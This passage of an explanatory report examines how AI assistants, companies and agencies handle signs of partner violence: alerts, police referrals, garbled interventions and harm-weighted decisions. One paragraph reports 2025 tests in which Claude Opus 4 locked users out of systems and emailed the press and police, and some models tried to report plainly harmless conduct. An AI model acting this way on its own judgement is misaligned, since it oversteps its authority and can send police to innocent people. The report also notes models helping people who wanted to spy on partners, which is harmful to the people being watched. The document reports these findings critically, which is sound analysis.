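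Adding a long list of warnings to every answer could make matters worse, since participants complained 71 times that answers were overwhelming. Prakash and colleagues suggest tying warnings to the user's question, but haven't tested this. They also didn't follow anyone who acted on the advice, so their study measures the quality of the answers but not how many people the answers harmed.

An assistant may also be advising the abuser. Of the 193 questions, 54 seemed to come from people who wanted to spy on a partner, and all four models gave some help with such questions. Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of these questions, though the researchers seem to have graded only six for each.

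### Newer models

For *HelpBench* (2026), Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues tested 18 models newer than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, including GPT 5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. They rephrased 450 Reddit questions about digital privacy and security. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each question, and another model graded the answers. The average score was 82 percent, but 14 percent of answers scored below 65 percent.

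Some of the worst failures involved abuse. When asked about removing spyware, most models gave technical instructions without warning that sudden removal could provoke a physical attack. One model's advice on hiding a person's location from an abuser included going shopping in disguise, on the grounds that "abusers rarely go to stores midday".

HelpBench covers digital security in general, so its average doesn't show how often models fail abused users. An answer can also score well despite a dangerous omission. Each item in a marking scheme is worth up to five points, so an answer that leaves out only the warning about escalation can still score 20 out of 25, or 80 percent. More capable models have since come out and may do better, but in Meiklejohn and colleagues' results, newer versions of a model usually scored about the same as older ones.

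A model can't give the right warning if it doesn't detect the abuse. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (Prama, Fudolig and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 475 posts from a Reddit forum for relationship advice. The researchers rewrote each post to cover every combination of male and female victim and abuser, then asked the models whether it described partner violence. A GPT model identified partner violence in 16 percent of the posts when a man was abusing a woman and 12 percent when a woman was abusing a man. Grok 3 showed a similar gap. For Gemini 3 and Llama 4, the gap was less than one percentage point.

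The choice of model mattered more. Llama 4 found violence about twice as often as the GPT model in the same posts. Nobody had established which posts described abuse, so the study can't show which model was more accurate. Gemini's figures for male couples and female couples are also identical in all ten categories, which may be a copying error.

A model with a low threshold for flagging abuse will warn more victims, but also more people whose relationships are merely unhappy. An unneeded paragraph of advice does little damage, but the mistakes would be much more serious if the same judgement triggered a call to the police.

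### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

A parent can link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's if the teenager agrees. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the parent may then get an alert if trained reviewers find a serious concern about self-harm or signs of disordered eating, or if OpenAI closes the teenager's account because of conversations about acts of violence. OpenAI added the alerts about violence in July 2026. Alerts are on by default. They briefly describe the type of concern, but the parent can't read the conversation through the parental controls.

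In *家長控制簡介* (2025), its announcement of parental controls, OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false alarms but argues that alerting a parent is better than staying silent. That is probably right for most teenagers in a crisis, but the argument holds only if the parent helps.

Suppose a boy tells ChatGPT that he wants to die because his father beats him, and his account is linked to his father's. The father gets an alert about self-harm. The alert doesn't mention the beatings, but the father can demand the boy's phone and read the conversation. The boy could have unlinked the accounts earlier, but OpenAI would have told his father. The boy can link to only one parent at a time, so he can't have his mother alerted as well. OpenAI's guidance to families doesn't describe an exception for a dangerous parent or another adult who would get the alert instead. A reviewer who read about the beatings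 might hold the alert back, but OpenAI doesn't promise this in the guidance.

When OpenAI announced its parental controls, it was also working out when to contact emergency services, for example if a life was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent. A condition like that wouldn't help a boy whose violent father answers immediately.

OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* explains that adults can choose one person to receive alerts about them. This person must accept the role, and the alerts concern only suicide. If the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Human reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a short message saying that suicide came up in a worrying way. The contact doesn't receive the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* justifies the feature with expert guidance that social connection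 is one of the most important protections against suicide.

Because the user chooses the contact, this system is safer than one that alerts a relative automatically. But a controlling husband can insist that his wife choose him, or she may have chosen him before he became violent. An alert would tell him that she may be suicidal. He could use that against her in a custody dispute, or try to have her committed. The advance notice at least gives her some time to prepare. OpenAI's guidance on parental controls doesn't mention this notice for teenagers.

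### Referring users to the police

OpenAI's police referrals concern users who may harm someone else. The person a referral is meant to protect may not know that the conversation exists.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company decides when to report a user to the police. Automated systems flag conversations, and trained staff read them in context. The staff can dismiss the flag, close the account or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. If that investigation finds an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police. It doesn't require the user to have named a target, a method and a time.

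OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. That is roughly one for every 3.5 million users, based on the 700 million or so weekly users ChatGPT had in August 2025. The company gave no breakdown, as *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out, and no earlier figure for comparison. The total doesn't show how many referrals were mistaken or what happened to the people involved. OpenAI will begin publishing regular reports in early 2027, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026).

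A Florida case shows how a referral can work well. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), citing USA Today, reports that a 25-year-old man began writing to ChatGPT in March 2026 about a break-up and later described plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May, federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office, and officers went to check that the woman was safe. She had ended the relationship by phone because she feared his reaction. He had kept contacting her from different numbers, and she had saved screenshots of his messages.

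Officers arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation with no prison time. According to 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), he must stay away from her, may not have a gun and must wear an electronic tag for the first two years.

The man had told ChatGPT that she didn't know about his threats, so the referral revealed a danger she couldn't have seen. Because it came from a company, he had less reason to blame her for the police's involvement. Her screenshots also gave officers evidence beyond the chat. Other referrals may lack these advantages. If officers have only an ambiguous conversation, they may question a man, find no grounds for an arrest and leave him free to retaliate. Even in the Florida case, the woman's safety now depends partly on how well the authorities enforce the no-contact order.

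Anthropic, which makes Claude, also reports users. In *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, Wilkins (2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two Anthropic referrals within six weeks, one involving an alleged threat to the company's chief executive. Brinsa criticises Anthropic for publishing no threshold for referrals. Without one, users can't know what might lead the company to report them.

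### Blame for not reporting

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of a person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that staff had reviewed and closed the account but had not told the police because they saw no credible and imminent planning. OpenAI discovered the killer's second account only after the killer's name became public.

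The Canadian government summoned OpenAI's executives. O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible and would now refer the same account to the police. *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California for allegedly failing to give warning. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reports that 30 new suits over the shooting brought the total against the company above 50.

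Nobody knows whether a referral would have saved lives. The attack came about eight months after OpenAI closed the account. Police might have found a weapon or arranged treatment, or they might have found no reason to act. There is no public count of similar accounts whose owners never hurt anyone. Suppose OpenAI closes 1,000 such accounts a year and two of the owners later attack someone. Referring them all would send police to 998 people who would not have attacked anyone. That could still be worthwhile if the visits often prevented massacres and rarely did harm, but there is no evidence on either point.

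The lawsuits give companies a reason to report more users anyway. A company that stays silent before an attack may face dozens of claims, whereas someone harmed by a needless police visit may never learn that a chatbot conversation led to it. Doctors deciding whether to hospitalise a patient face similar pressure. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) calls for companies to be more open rather than to report more users. Openness would help most if companies published both how many referrals they made and what happened after each one.

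### Should an assistant report someone on its own initiative?

In the cases so far, company staff decided whether to call the police. An assistant that can send emails or operate other software could contact someone without asking anyone first.

Both companies have discouraged this. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, Anthropic accepts that Claude could in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders after trying everything else. For now, however, it asks Claude to basically rule this out unless the people it works for have authorised it. Anthropic's reasons are that Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, that mistakes could do serious harm and that society has no arrangements for handling such reports. It admits that Claude may therefore do less than an exemplary human professional would.

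The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, told the assistant not to act as an enforcer of laws or morality, and gave whistleblowing as an example. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, which also favours restraint. Anthropic's rule depends on Claude's present abilities and could change as they improve, whereas OpenAI's 2025 rule concerned the assistant's role, so better judgement alone would not be a reason to drop it.

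Tests in 2025 showed why companies might want such rules. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to a computer, told it to take initiative and showed it evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. The model often took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing the press and police. Later that year, Anthropic tested models from several developers with Petri, a tool that runs simulated conversations. Some models tried to report companies even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. These tests used older models and mostly involved misconduct at work, so they are weak evidence about how a current assistant would respond to family violence.

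There is still a serious case for letting assistants act, because a woman may be unable to call for help herself and a human review may take too long. Society also expects some professionals to break a confidence when a life is at stake. 虎嗅网 compares the Florida case to the Tarasoff principle, from an American court case, under which a therapist may have to protect someone a patient threatens. But a therapist usually knows the patient and can ask more questions before deciding, while an assistant may have only a few messages. An abuser could have typed those messages on his wife's phone to get the police sent to her home.

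Even a low error rate could also lead an assistant to make many mistaken police calls. If it had 10 million conversations a week about violence or abuse and wrongly called the police in one out of every 10,000, it would make 1,000 mistaken calls a week, about five times as many referrals as OpenAI reported for a whole quarter. Fear of such calls could also stop people from confiding in an assistant, as fear of child protection stopped mothers in Providence from confiding in professionals. 虎嗅网 raises the same concern about referrals by company staff.

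When the user is in danger, an assistant can help her in many ways without contacting anyone itself. It can ask whether her phone is safe to use, find a local helpline, explain what the police are likely to do and help her write a message to someone she trusts. She can then decide whether to send it, based on what she knows about the man threatening her at home. This approach won't work when the user is threatening someone else, so the company's staff still have to decide whether to warn that person or the police.

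## How a system can weigh the consequences of a flag before acting

A woman deciding whether to ask for help can judge how the man threatening her will react. An agency that receives a flag usually knows far less about him. A risk score can't make up for this, because the same action can protect one group of people and endanger another group whose risk is higher. The agency has to compare the actions open to it, including doing nothing.

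Suppose a housing association's software flags a tenant as a possible victim of partner violence because she has asked for three repairs to her bedroom door in a year. Staff could leave her alone, have a housing officer speak to her in private, or ask the police to visit. A private conversation would let the officer offer help and ask her what she wants. For each option, staff need to work out who will learn of it, what her partner may infer, what he can do, and whether any help will arrive.

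| Action | Who learns of it | What her partner may infer | What he can do | What help arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | Nothing | Carry on as before | None |
| Quiet offer during a routine inspection | The tenant | Little, if inspections are common | Question her if he finds a leaflet | Advice, and a refuge place if one is free |
| Visible police visit | The tenant, her partner, the neighbours | That someone reported him, and perhaps who | Punish her once the officers leave | Protection while officers are there, or for longer if they arrest him |

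The last column is easy to forget. If the refuge has no free beds, the offer does little to help her, and her partner could still discover it.

### Comparing the expected harm

Staff then estimate the chance of serious harm under each option. In this invented example, they think the suspicion has a 0.4 chance of being true.

| Action | Chance of harm if the suspicion is true | If it is false | Expected harm |
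|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Quiet offer | 0.22 | 0 | 0.088 |
| Visit, source stays hidden | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.072 |
| Visit, partner discovers the source | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.192 |

The last column is the first chance times 0.4 plus the second chance times 0.6. If q is the chance that her partner discovers the source, the expected harm from a visit is 0.072 + 0.12q. The visit is the best option only when q is below about 0.13. Between 0.13 and 0.40, it is worse than the quiet offer but better than doing nothing, and above 0.40 it is worse than doing nothing.

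### When the numbers are uncertain

Better evidence of abuse helps only to a limited extent. Even if staff were certain that the partner was violent, the visit would be best only when q was below about 0.23. If they thought the chance of violence was 0.2, the visit would never be best, because too many visits would go to homes where nothing was wrong.

Staff will rarely know q precisely. Suppose they know only that it lies between 0.1 and 0.5. In 1,000 such cases, choosing visits over quiet offers would harm 4 fewer people at best and 44 more at worst. The quiet offer is safer unless staff have good reason to think q is close to 0.1.

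They may also be able to find out more before they choose. Suppose q is 0.05 in half of the cases and 0.35 in the other half, and staff can't tell which is which. The average is 0.20, so visiting everyone would leave 96 people harmed per 1,000, compared with 88 if everyone got a quiet offer. If the officer can safely ask each tenant who else knows about the violence, staff can use the answers to arrange visits for the first half and quiet help for the second. About 83 people per 1,000 would then be harmed.

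The estimate for the quiet offer needs as much scrutiny as the one for the visit. If the offer cut the chance of harm to 0.18 instead of 0.22, a visit could at best equal it. If the offer achieved nothing, the visit would be the best option up to a q of 0.40. The offer could indeed achieve nothing, since the services that followed a high-risk grade in Manchester seem to have had almost no effect on repeat violence.

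An estimate of q averaged across all past visits will probably be too low. The calculation uses q only for cases where the suspicion is true, and a violent man knows exactly what he did and who could have seen it. The average also includes visits to innocent men, who may have no idea why the police came. Leaving q out because nobody can measure it well would still be worse, since that amounts to setting it at zero.

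### Why acting only on reports silences people

Confidentiality can't keep q low when only one person could have made the report. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) proposed a different kind of protection. In their model, an *agent* may do something wrong, such as take bribes. A *monitor* sees what the agent does, and a *principal* can intervene but has to rely on the monitor's reports. In partner violence, these would be the abuser, the victim and the agency.

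The principal first commits to two rates of intervention, one for cases with a report and one for cases without. The agent then decides whether to misbehave and what he will do to the monitor if there is an intervention. The monitor decides whether to report. The agent sees whether there is an intervention but never sees her report.

Suppose the agency visits every home it gets a report from and no others. A visit then proves that someone reported. The man can tell his partner that if anyone comes to the door, he will hurt her badly. If she stays silent, nobody comes and he never has to carry out the threat, so he can make it as terrible as he likes. The agency gets no reports and may conclude that there is no violence.

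*Garbling* means deliberately adding chance to interventions so that an intervention doesn't reveal who reported. If the agency also visits some homes without a report, silence no longer guarantees her safety, so she gains less by obeying him. He will also sometimes face a visit that she did nothing to cause, and must then either carry out his threat or show that he was bluffing. Under the model's assumptions, carrying it out leaves him worse off.

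Suppose that women in 10 of 100 homes report. If the agency visits eight of those 10 homes and no others, every visit follows a report. If it also visits 18 of the other 90 homes, eight of the 26 visits follow a report, or 31 percent. If it then halves the rate at which it visits each group, the share is still 31 percent. What a man can infer from a visit therefore depends on the ratio between the two rates, not on the number of visits.

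Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude from this that, as a rule of thumb, the agency should first lower the ratio until people start to complain, then raise both rates together until complaints fall. As long as the ratio stays the same, the agency can also use complaints to estimate changes in misbehavior, even if some complaints are false. If complaints drop from 12 to 7 percent when the agency doubles both rates, then in the model at least 5 percent of agents have stopped misbehaving.

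The amount of garbling needed depends heavily on how much the agent loses by retaliating. In the paper's numerical illustration, he gains 5 from misbehaving and loses 10 if the principal intervenes, so the principal has to act on at least half of all reports to deter him. Under its formulas, the best policy is then to act on half of the reports and on about 5 percent of cases without one. If the agent lost only a tenth as much by retaliating, the principal would have to act on about 22 percent of cases without a report. Garbling probably works less well in the home than in the workplace, because a man who hits his partner in private may expect to lose nothing by it, while a manager who sacks an informant may face a lawsuit.

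Chassang and Padró i Miquel also offer an anecdote from British accounting. Until 2004 the regulator investigated companies' accounts only after a complaint, and received about four complaints a year. It then began checking between 180 and 270 companies a year on its own initiative, and complaints rose to about 50 a year. A company's own auditor could now complain without the investigation revealing that they had. But European accounting standards changed over the same period, and Chassang and Padró i Miquel call the case only suggestive.

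### Tests with students of fear and with garment workers

Researchers have tested the idea mainly by garbling answers to surveys, which is much easier than garbling interventions. In an older method, randomised response, people roll a die in secret. For example, they say "yes" if it lands on 1 or 2, and otherwise answer truthfully. But a frightened person can ignore the die and say "no", and if everyone does that, a "yes" is incriminating again. In *hard garbling*, the survey software records every "yes" as a "yes" and changes a fixed share of the "no" answers to "yes".

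*Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) compared these methods in laboratory experiments. Hard garbling got more information out of people than direct questions did, as the theory predicted. Randomised response also worked better than the theory predicted, and false accusations slightly but persistently biased the estimates. Behaviour moved towards the theory's predictions when participants could learn from other people's experience. An earlier version of the paper (Chassang and Zehnder, 2019) concluded that organisations can't systematically rely on randomised response, whereas hard garbling should keep working once people have learned how the system behaves.

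The first test outside a laboratory took place at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,245 workers by phone about their supervisors' behaviour over the past year. They asked some workers directly and used hard garbling with others, recording 20 percent of "no" answers as "yes".

| Behaviour by the supervisor | Share reporting it when asked directly | Increase with hard garbling |
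|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points (45%) |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points (290%) |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points (271%) |

All three increases were statistically significant. Two other measures, friendly conversation before the sensitive questions and not asking for the worker's team, had no clear effect.

The researchers can recover the real rate because they know how much noise they added. They subtract 0.2 from the recorded share of "yes" answers and divide by 0.8. For example, if 24.6 percent of recorded answers are "yes", about 5.7 percent of workers reported harassment, which was the estimated rate for physical harassment across the garbled groups. At that rate, a leaked "yes" has only about a 23 percent chance of coming from a worker who reported harassment. The noise protects only the record, because the interviewer still hears the worker's answer on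 the phone.

Workers in the garbled groups seem to have responded to the garbling itself, rather than just to the interviewer telling them that the system was safe. Boudreau and colleagues asked everyone another sensitive question directly, about supervisors blocking requests for leave, and workers in the garbled groups were no more likely to say "yes" to it. About 9 percent of the workers in these groups got at least one question about the method wrong, but the effects remained when the researchers treated all of those workers' harassment answers as "no".

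Nobody had an independent record of the harassment, so the study can't prove that the additional reports were true. In *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2025) report that they have since replicated the main result and set out a larger trial with 5,377 workers. To see whether garbling produces false reports, they ask workers about fatal accidents at the factory, which newspaper reports can confirm. They also compare garbling rates of 1 and 20 percent. If 1 percent encourages nearly as many people to report, organisations could protect those who report with far fewer false entries.

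A common safeguard is to act only when two people complain. In the survey, if one worker on a team reported sexual harassment, the estimated chance that a second did too was 8 percent, so requiring two complaints would miss most victims.

These experiments support the first half of the theory, that people say more when nobody can prove what they said. They don't test whether random visits would protect anyone from revenge, because no garbled answer led to an investigation of a manager.

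### The cost of acting without a report

Garbling interventions sends officials to people nobody has complained about, whereas garbling a survey puts false entries in a database. In the model's best outcome, the policy deters all wrongdoing, so nobody has anything to report and every intervention that still takes place falls on an innocent person.

Under the best policy, an agency may also ignore some genuine reports. With 1,000 families and 50 reports, an agency using the rates in the paper's illustration would visit 25 of the reported families and about 49 of the others. Few agencies could defend that if a child died in one of the 25 reported families they hadn't visited. The same formulas suggest that the agency could follow up every report by raising the rate of visits to unreported families only slightly, from about 5.2 to 5.4 percent.

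Whether random action is acceptable depends on how it affects the people chosen. A routine flat inspection is a small nuisance for most tenants. Arresting a man at random would be indefensible, no matter how many victims it encouraged to come forward, because police need grounds to believe he has committed a crime. Removing a child at random would be even worse. The child would be harmed so that people in other families could report safely, and in Sweden court-ordered removal sharply increased deaths among children in borderline cases.

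An agency can instead use random selection only for the mildest step. The housing association could inspect a random one in five flats each year and add the flagged flats to the list. Any arrest would still depend on what officers found or what the tenant told them. But even mild steps do some harm. At the rate in the worked example, police visits to 1,000 homes where nothing was wrong would seriously harm 20 people. A man who punishes his partner after any official visit would also hurt her even if she had said nothing.

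### Should harm caused count for more?

The worked example treats every injury alike, whether the agency caused it or failed to prevent it. Many people think that causing harm is worse. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned that view into a formula for use in automated decisions:

V = U − λh

Here U measures how well things turn out for the person, h is the harm that the action caused, and λ is the extra weight given to that harm. To find h, compare the person's outcome with what would have happened under a default action, such as leaving them alone:

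h = the expected value of max(0, U under the default − U under the action taken)

The maximum ensures that only losses count, so a benefit to one person can't cancel out harm to another. If λ is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary expected benefit. If λ is 1, an injury that the agency caused counts twice as much as one it failed to prevent.

Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom then die. A second cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Both treatments have an 80 percent survival rate, but the second kills some people who would have recovered on their own. They make up 10 percent of all patients, so h is 0.1 for the second treatment and zero for the first. The first treatment therefore scores higher whenever λ is above zero.

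The penalty is most useful when two options do almost equally well. Using a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole fitted to trial data, Richens and colleagues found that a somewhat lower dose reduced h by 90 percent and the benefit by only 2 percent. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar penalty to software that learns from the results of its actions.

The penalty can also change the choice for the flagged tenant. If q is 0.10, 84 people are harmed per 1,000 cases with visits and 88 with quiet offers, so visits are slightly better before the penalty is applied. But visits cause at least 18 of those 84 injuries, 12 in homes where the suspicion was false and six where the partner discovered the source. If quiet offers cause none, any λ above about 0.22 makes them the better choice.

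The main practical difficulty with that "if" is that data can set only limits on h, as Kallus proved. At the other extreme, everyone harmed after a quiet offer might have stayed safe without it. The offers would then have caused 88 injuries and prevented 120 others. With a λ above 0.36, the formula would favour doing nothing, even though 120 people would then come to harm instead of 88. An agency that used worst-case figures and a large λ could decide against almost any help.

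Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that comparing options by counterfactual harm can also produce a circular ranking. In their invented example, doctors can leave tuberculosis patients untreated or give them strong or weak antibiotics. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics are at least as likely to leave a patient better off as worse off, and the same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds of patients would do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment. A hospital that switched from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, checking for harm each time, would end up with a treatment that left most of its patients worse off than no treatment would.

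The circle arises because these comparisons count how many people do better or worse, but not by how much. Sawant and Stensrud would instead rank treatments by their average value to patients, which can't produce a circle and doesn't require knowing what would have happened to each person. The drawback is that their ranking distinguishes harm caused from harm not prevented only through the value it puts on each outcome.

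An agency can also avoid the circle by always using the same default, but its choice of default affects what counts as harm. If the default is doing nothing, the agency can cancel a successful programme of visits without causing any "harm", since the families merely lose help. Injuries that result from the cancellation do count as harm if the default is current practice.

Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, start from the policy already in use. They limit the worst-case harm a change could cause, then look for the change that does the most good within that limit. They give priority to groups with the largest benefit relative to their worst-case harm. In a much-debated example they discuss, a treatment lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points in both women and men. Among women it saves 28 percent and kills nobody, while among men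 it saves 49 percent and kills 21 percent. They would treat women first if there wasn't enough for everyone, but find it very hard to say whether to withhold the treatment from men when there is enough.

Protective agencies can reasonably use a modest λ to choose between options with similar results. It discourages staff from taking a real risk with someone's safety for a tiny expected gain. A large λ is harder to justify, because an agency that never acts scores zero on harm caused, even if the people it ignored die.

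### Making contact safely

The quiet offer is the best choice over much of the range in the worked example, but only if it stays private. Boudreau and colleagues took some care over privacy when they surveyed workers in Bangladesh. Interviewers phoned workers outside working hours. In the first call they only introduced the survey and asked for a time when the worker could talk in private, leaving the sensitive questions for a second call. Managers received only combined results.

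A housing officer could do much the same. The first message should mention the door repair and not abuse, because the tenant's partner may read it. When she answers the phone, the officer can ask whether it is a good time to talk about the repair, and she can say "no" even if her partner is listening. If her partner is home during the inspection, the officer inspects the door and leaves. Once the officer and tenant are alone, the officer can ask which number is safe to call, at what hours, and whether to leave messages. If she needs an interpreter, the interpreter shouldn't be a relative.

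She should also be able to decide separately whether to talk to an adviser, let the association keep a note or involve the police. Most of the Rohingya refugees whom Human Rights Watch interviewed thought they had registered only for aid and a headcount, which shows how easily consent to one thing can be taken as consent to another. Before she says anything, the officer should explain what staff can't keep secret, such as serious danger to a child. Refusing must also not count against her. If the software treated a refused offer as a sign of risk, saying no could bring the police visit she was trying to avoid.

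### Offering help to everyone

If only flagged people get a private conversation, the conversation can reveal that they were flagged. A clinic can avoid this by seeing every patient alone for a few minutes, so that a husband asked to stay in the waiting room can't tell whether his wife was flagged. Allegheny County's Hello Baby programme likewise offers some support to every family with a newborn.

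Helping all 1,000 patients for five minutes each would take about 83 hours, compared with four hours for the 50 who are flagged. A clinic that doesn't have 83 hours could see the 50 flagged patients and 150 others chosen at random, which would take about 17 hours. Only a quarter of the people called in would then have a flag. This is garbling again, and few patients would resent the five minutes it takes.

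The clinic also has to control its records. A violent father who can log in to his child's medical file could read a nurse's note about his wife. Staff can keep such notes in a separate file, limit who can open it and delete flags that were never confirmed. But they need to keep enough to recognise a pattern, since three minor injuries may be more worrying together than any one alone. A good compromise is to record the injury in the ordinary file and the suspicion in the restricted one.

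### Emergencies

Comparing options takes time, and sometimes delay is the greatest danger. Suppose a neighbour hears screaming and a threat to kill. The suspicion now has a 0.9 probability of being true, and if it is true, the chance of serious harm within the hour is 0.80. A quiet offer would come too late to help much, lowering that chance only to 0.75. A police visit lowers it to 0.20, or to 0.30 if the man learns who called. Using 0.02 again for a false alarm, the expected harm is 0.72 with no action, about 0.68 with a quiet offer and at most about 0.27 with a visit. The visit is best whatever the value of q, so nobody should delay it to estimate q.

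Staff therefore need a short rule for such cases, agreed in advance. If someone may die or suffer serious injury before a private conversation is possible, and responders can reach them in time, staff should send help at once. They can still plan for retaliation, which becomes a risk again if officers leave the man at home.

### When the protected person objects

Suppose the tenant tells the housing officer that her partner is violent and asks for no police. Her objection is also evidence about the risk. If she says that nobody else knows about the door, staff might raise q from 0.1 to 0.6. Now that they know the violence is real, the expected harm is 0.33 from a visit, 0.30 from doing nothing and 0.22 from the quiet offer. Staff who overruled her because of the original figures would be ignoring the best information they had.

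An adult who understands the danger should normally decide. She will live with the consequences and may care about things the calculation leaves out, such as her job or her immigration status. Overruling people for their own good may also harm them, as forced hospital stays in Allegheny County seem to have done in borderline cases.

There are limits to following her wishes. Her partner may have told her what to say, so staff should ask her alone and, if possible, more than once. She may be too ill or frightened to weigh the choice. She also can't accept a risk on behalf of her children or a neighbour. When staff do overrule her, they should tell her first if it is safe, so that she can pack a bag or pick up the children before the police arrive.

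Children need a different arrangement, because the parent who would normally decide for them may be the danger. A five-year-old can't choose between staying at home and going into care, but may know who is at home at night and which aunt is safe, so staff should ask. A fifteen-year-old who begs a school counsellor not to ring her father may be right about what he would do. The counsellor shouldn't promise to keep the abuse secret, but can agree not to ring him and ask her which adult she trusts.

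If the options include removing a child from home, someone outside the agency that raised the flag should decide, usually a court. The agency's staff may lean towards removal to avoid blame. The judge needs estimates of the harm both from staying at home and from going into care. The child also needs a representative who doesn't work for the parents or the agency, because either may have something to lose from what the child says.

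For adults, a single member of staff usually has to make the decision not to intervene, and may be afraid to make it. Managers can help by asking for written reasons whichever way the decision goes. If an officer notes that the tenant asked for no police, that only she could have been the source, and that she has a safe number to call, a later inquiry can judge the decision by what the officer knew at the time.

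## How to test whether flagging harms people

To learn whether its flags leave people safer on the whole, an agency has to compare what happens with and without them. Written reasons help an inquiry judge a single decision, but they can't show this overall effect. The agency also has to decide in advance which harms to look for, because some will appear in places its staff don't normally check.

### Writing down how the action could do harm

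Programme designers often draw a logic model, a diagram of how a programme should lead to its intended result. In *'Dark logic'*, Bonell, Jamal and colleagues (2014) recommend drawing a second diagram that traces how the same programme could hurt people.

Bonell had seen the need for this in an English youth programme meant to reduce teenage pregnancy, drug use and exclusion from school. Teachers, social workers and other professionals picked out 13- to 15-year-olds who seemed at risk, and youth workers gave them extra lessons, sport and mentoring. Pregnancies were nearly four times as common among girls in the programme as among girls in similar areas without it. The evaluators had not assigned the areas at random and lost touch with many of the teenagers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They concluded that the programme was at best ineffective and probably harmful.

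The evaluators had not expected harm, so they had collected no figures that could explain it. They later learned that some local staff had met their recruitment targets by taking pupils whom schools sent to them instead of to normal lessons. Those pupils may have felt labelled as troublemakers. Such oversights were common. Of 43 evaluation plans that Bonell and colleagues checked, 14 didn't mention harm and only one included plans to study how harm might occur.

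They suggest three ways to build a dark logic model. Suppose a company plans to alert a parent when a teenager tells its assistant about self-harm. The company can first consider the pressures on each person involved. For example, a reviewer who fears blame for staying silent may send alerts in doubtful cases. It can also compare the plan with similar programmes. The mothers in Providence kept their appointments but hid their problems, and teenagers might likewise keep using the assistant but stop mentioning self-harm. Finally, it can ask people who know the setting, such as helpline staff and adults who grew up with a violent parent, how the alerts could cause harm.

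| Intended step | How it could go wrong | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The teenager writes about self-harm | Having heard about the alerts, the teenager hides it | Mentions of self-harm before and after teenagers learn about the alerts |
| A reviewer confirms the concern | The reviewer sends doubtful cases to avoid blame | How often an independent second reviewer agrees |
| A parent reads the alert | The parent is the reason for the distress | Private interviews with teenagers about who found out and what they did |
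| The parent helps | The parent shouts, takes the phone away, or ignores the alert after several false alarms | Injuries, contact with friends, and time until the parent seeks help |
| The teenager gets care | There is no appointment for months | Waiting times and hospital visits for self-harm |

The table can't show how likely any of this is, but the company can use it to decide what to measure. The table may also reveal a flaw that the company should fix before testing anything, for example by letting the teenager name another adult to receive the alerts.

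Researchers have used dark logic models in other fields. *Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)*, the plan for a trial of local volunteers who give advice on alcohol, sorted possible harms into five categories. *Hospital at home (virtual wards)* used one to find gaps in the evidence on treating hospital patients at home.

### Running the score silently

In a silent run, the software scores real cases as they arrive, but nobody who makes decisions sees the scores, so they can't influence the outcomes used to check them. The agency learns how well the scores separate people who later come to harm from those who don't, whether the data arrive in time, whether errors are more common for some groups, and how much work the flags would create. If the software flags 6 percent of 20,000 cases a year, an agency with staff for 400 visits needs to know that it will have 1,200 flags before it starts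 using them.

But a silent run can't show how people would react to flagging, such as what a husband would do after seeing a police car outside, or whether a mother would avoid a clinic for fear of being flagged. In the example of groups A and B, a silent run would have confirmed that B was at higher risk, making the agency even more confident in the policy that harmed 12 more people.

### New Zealand's plan to score newborns

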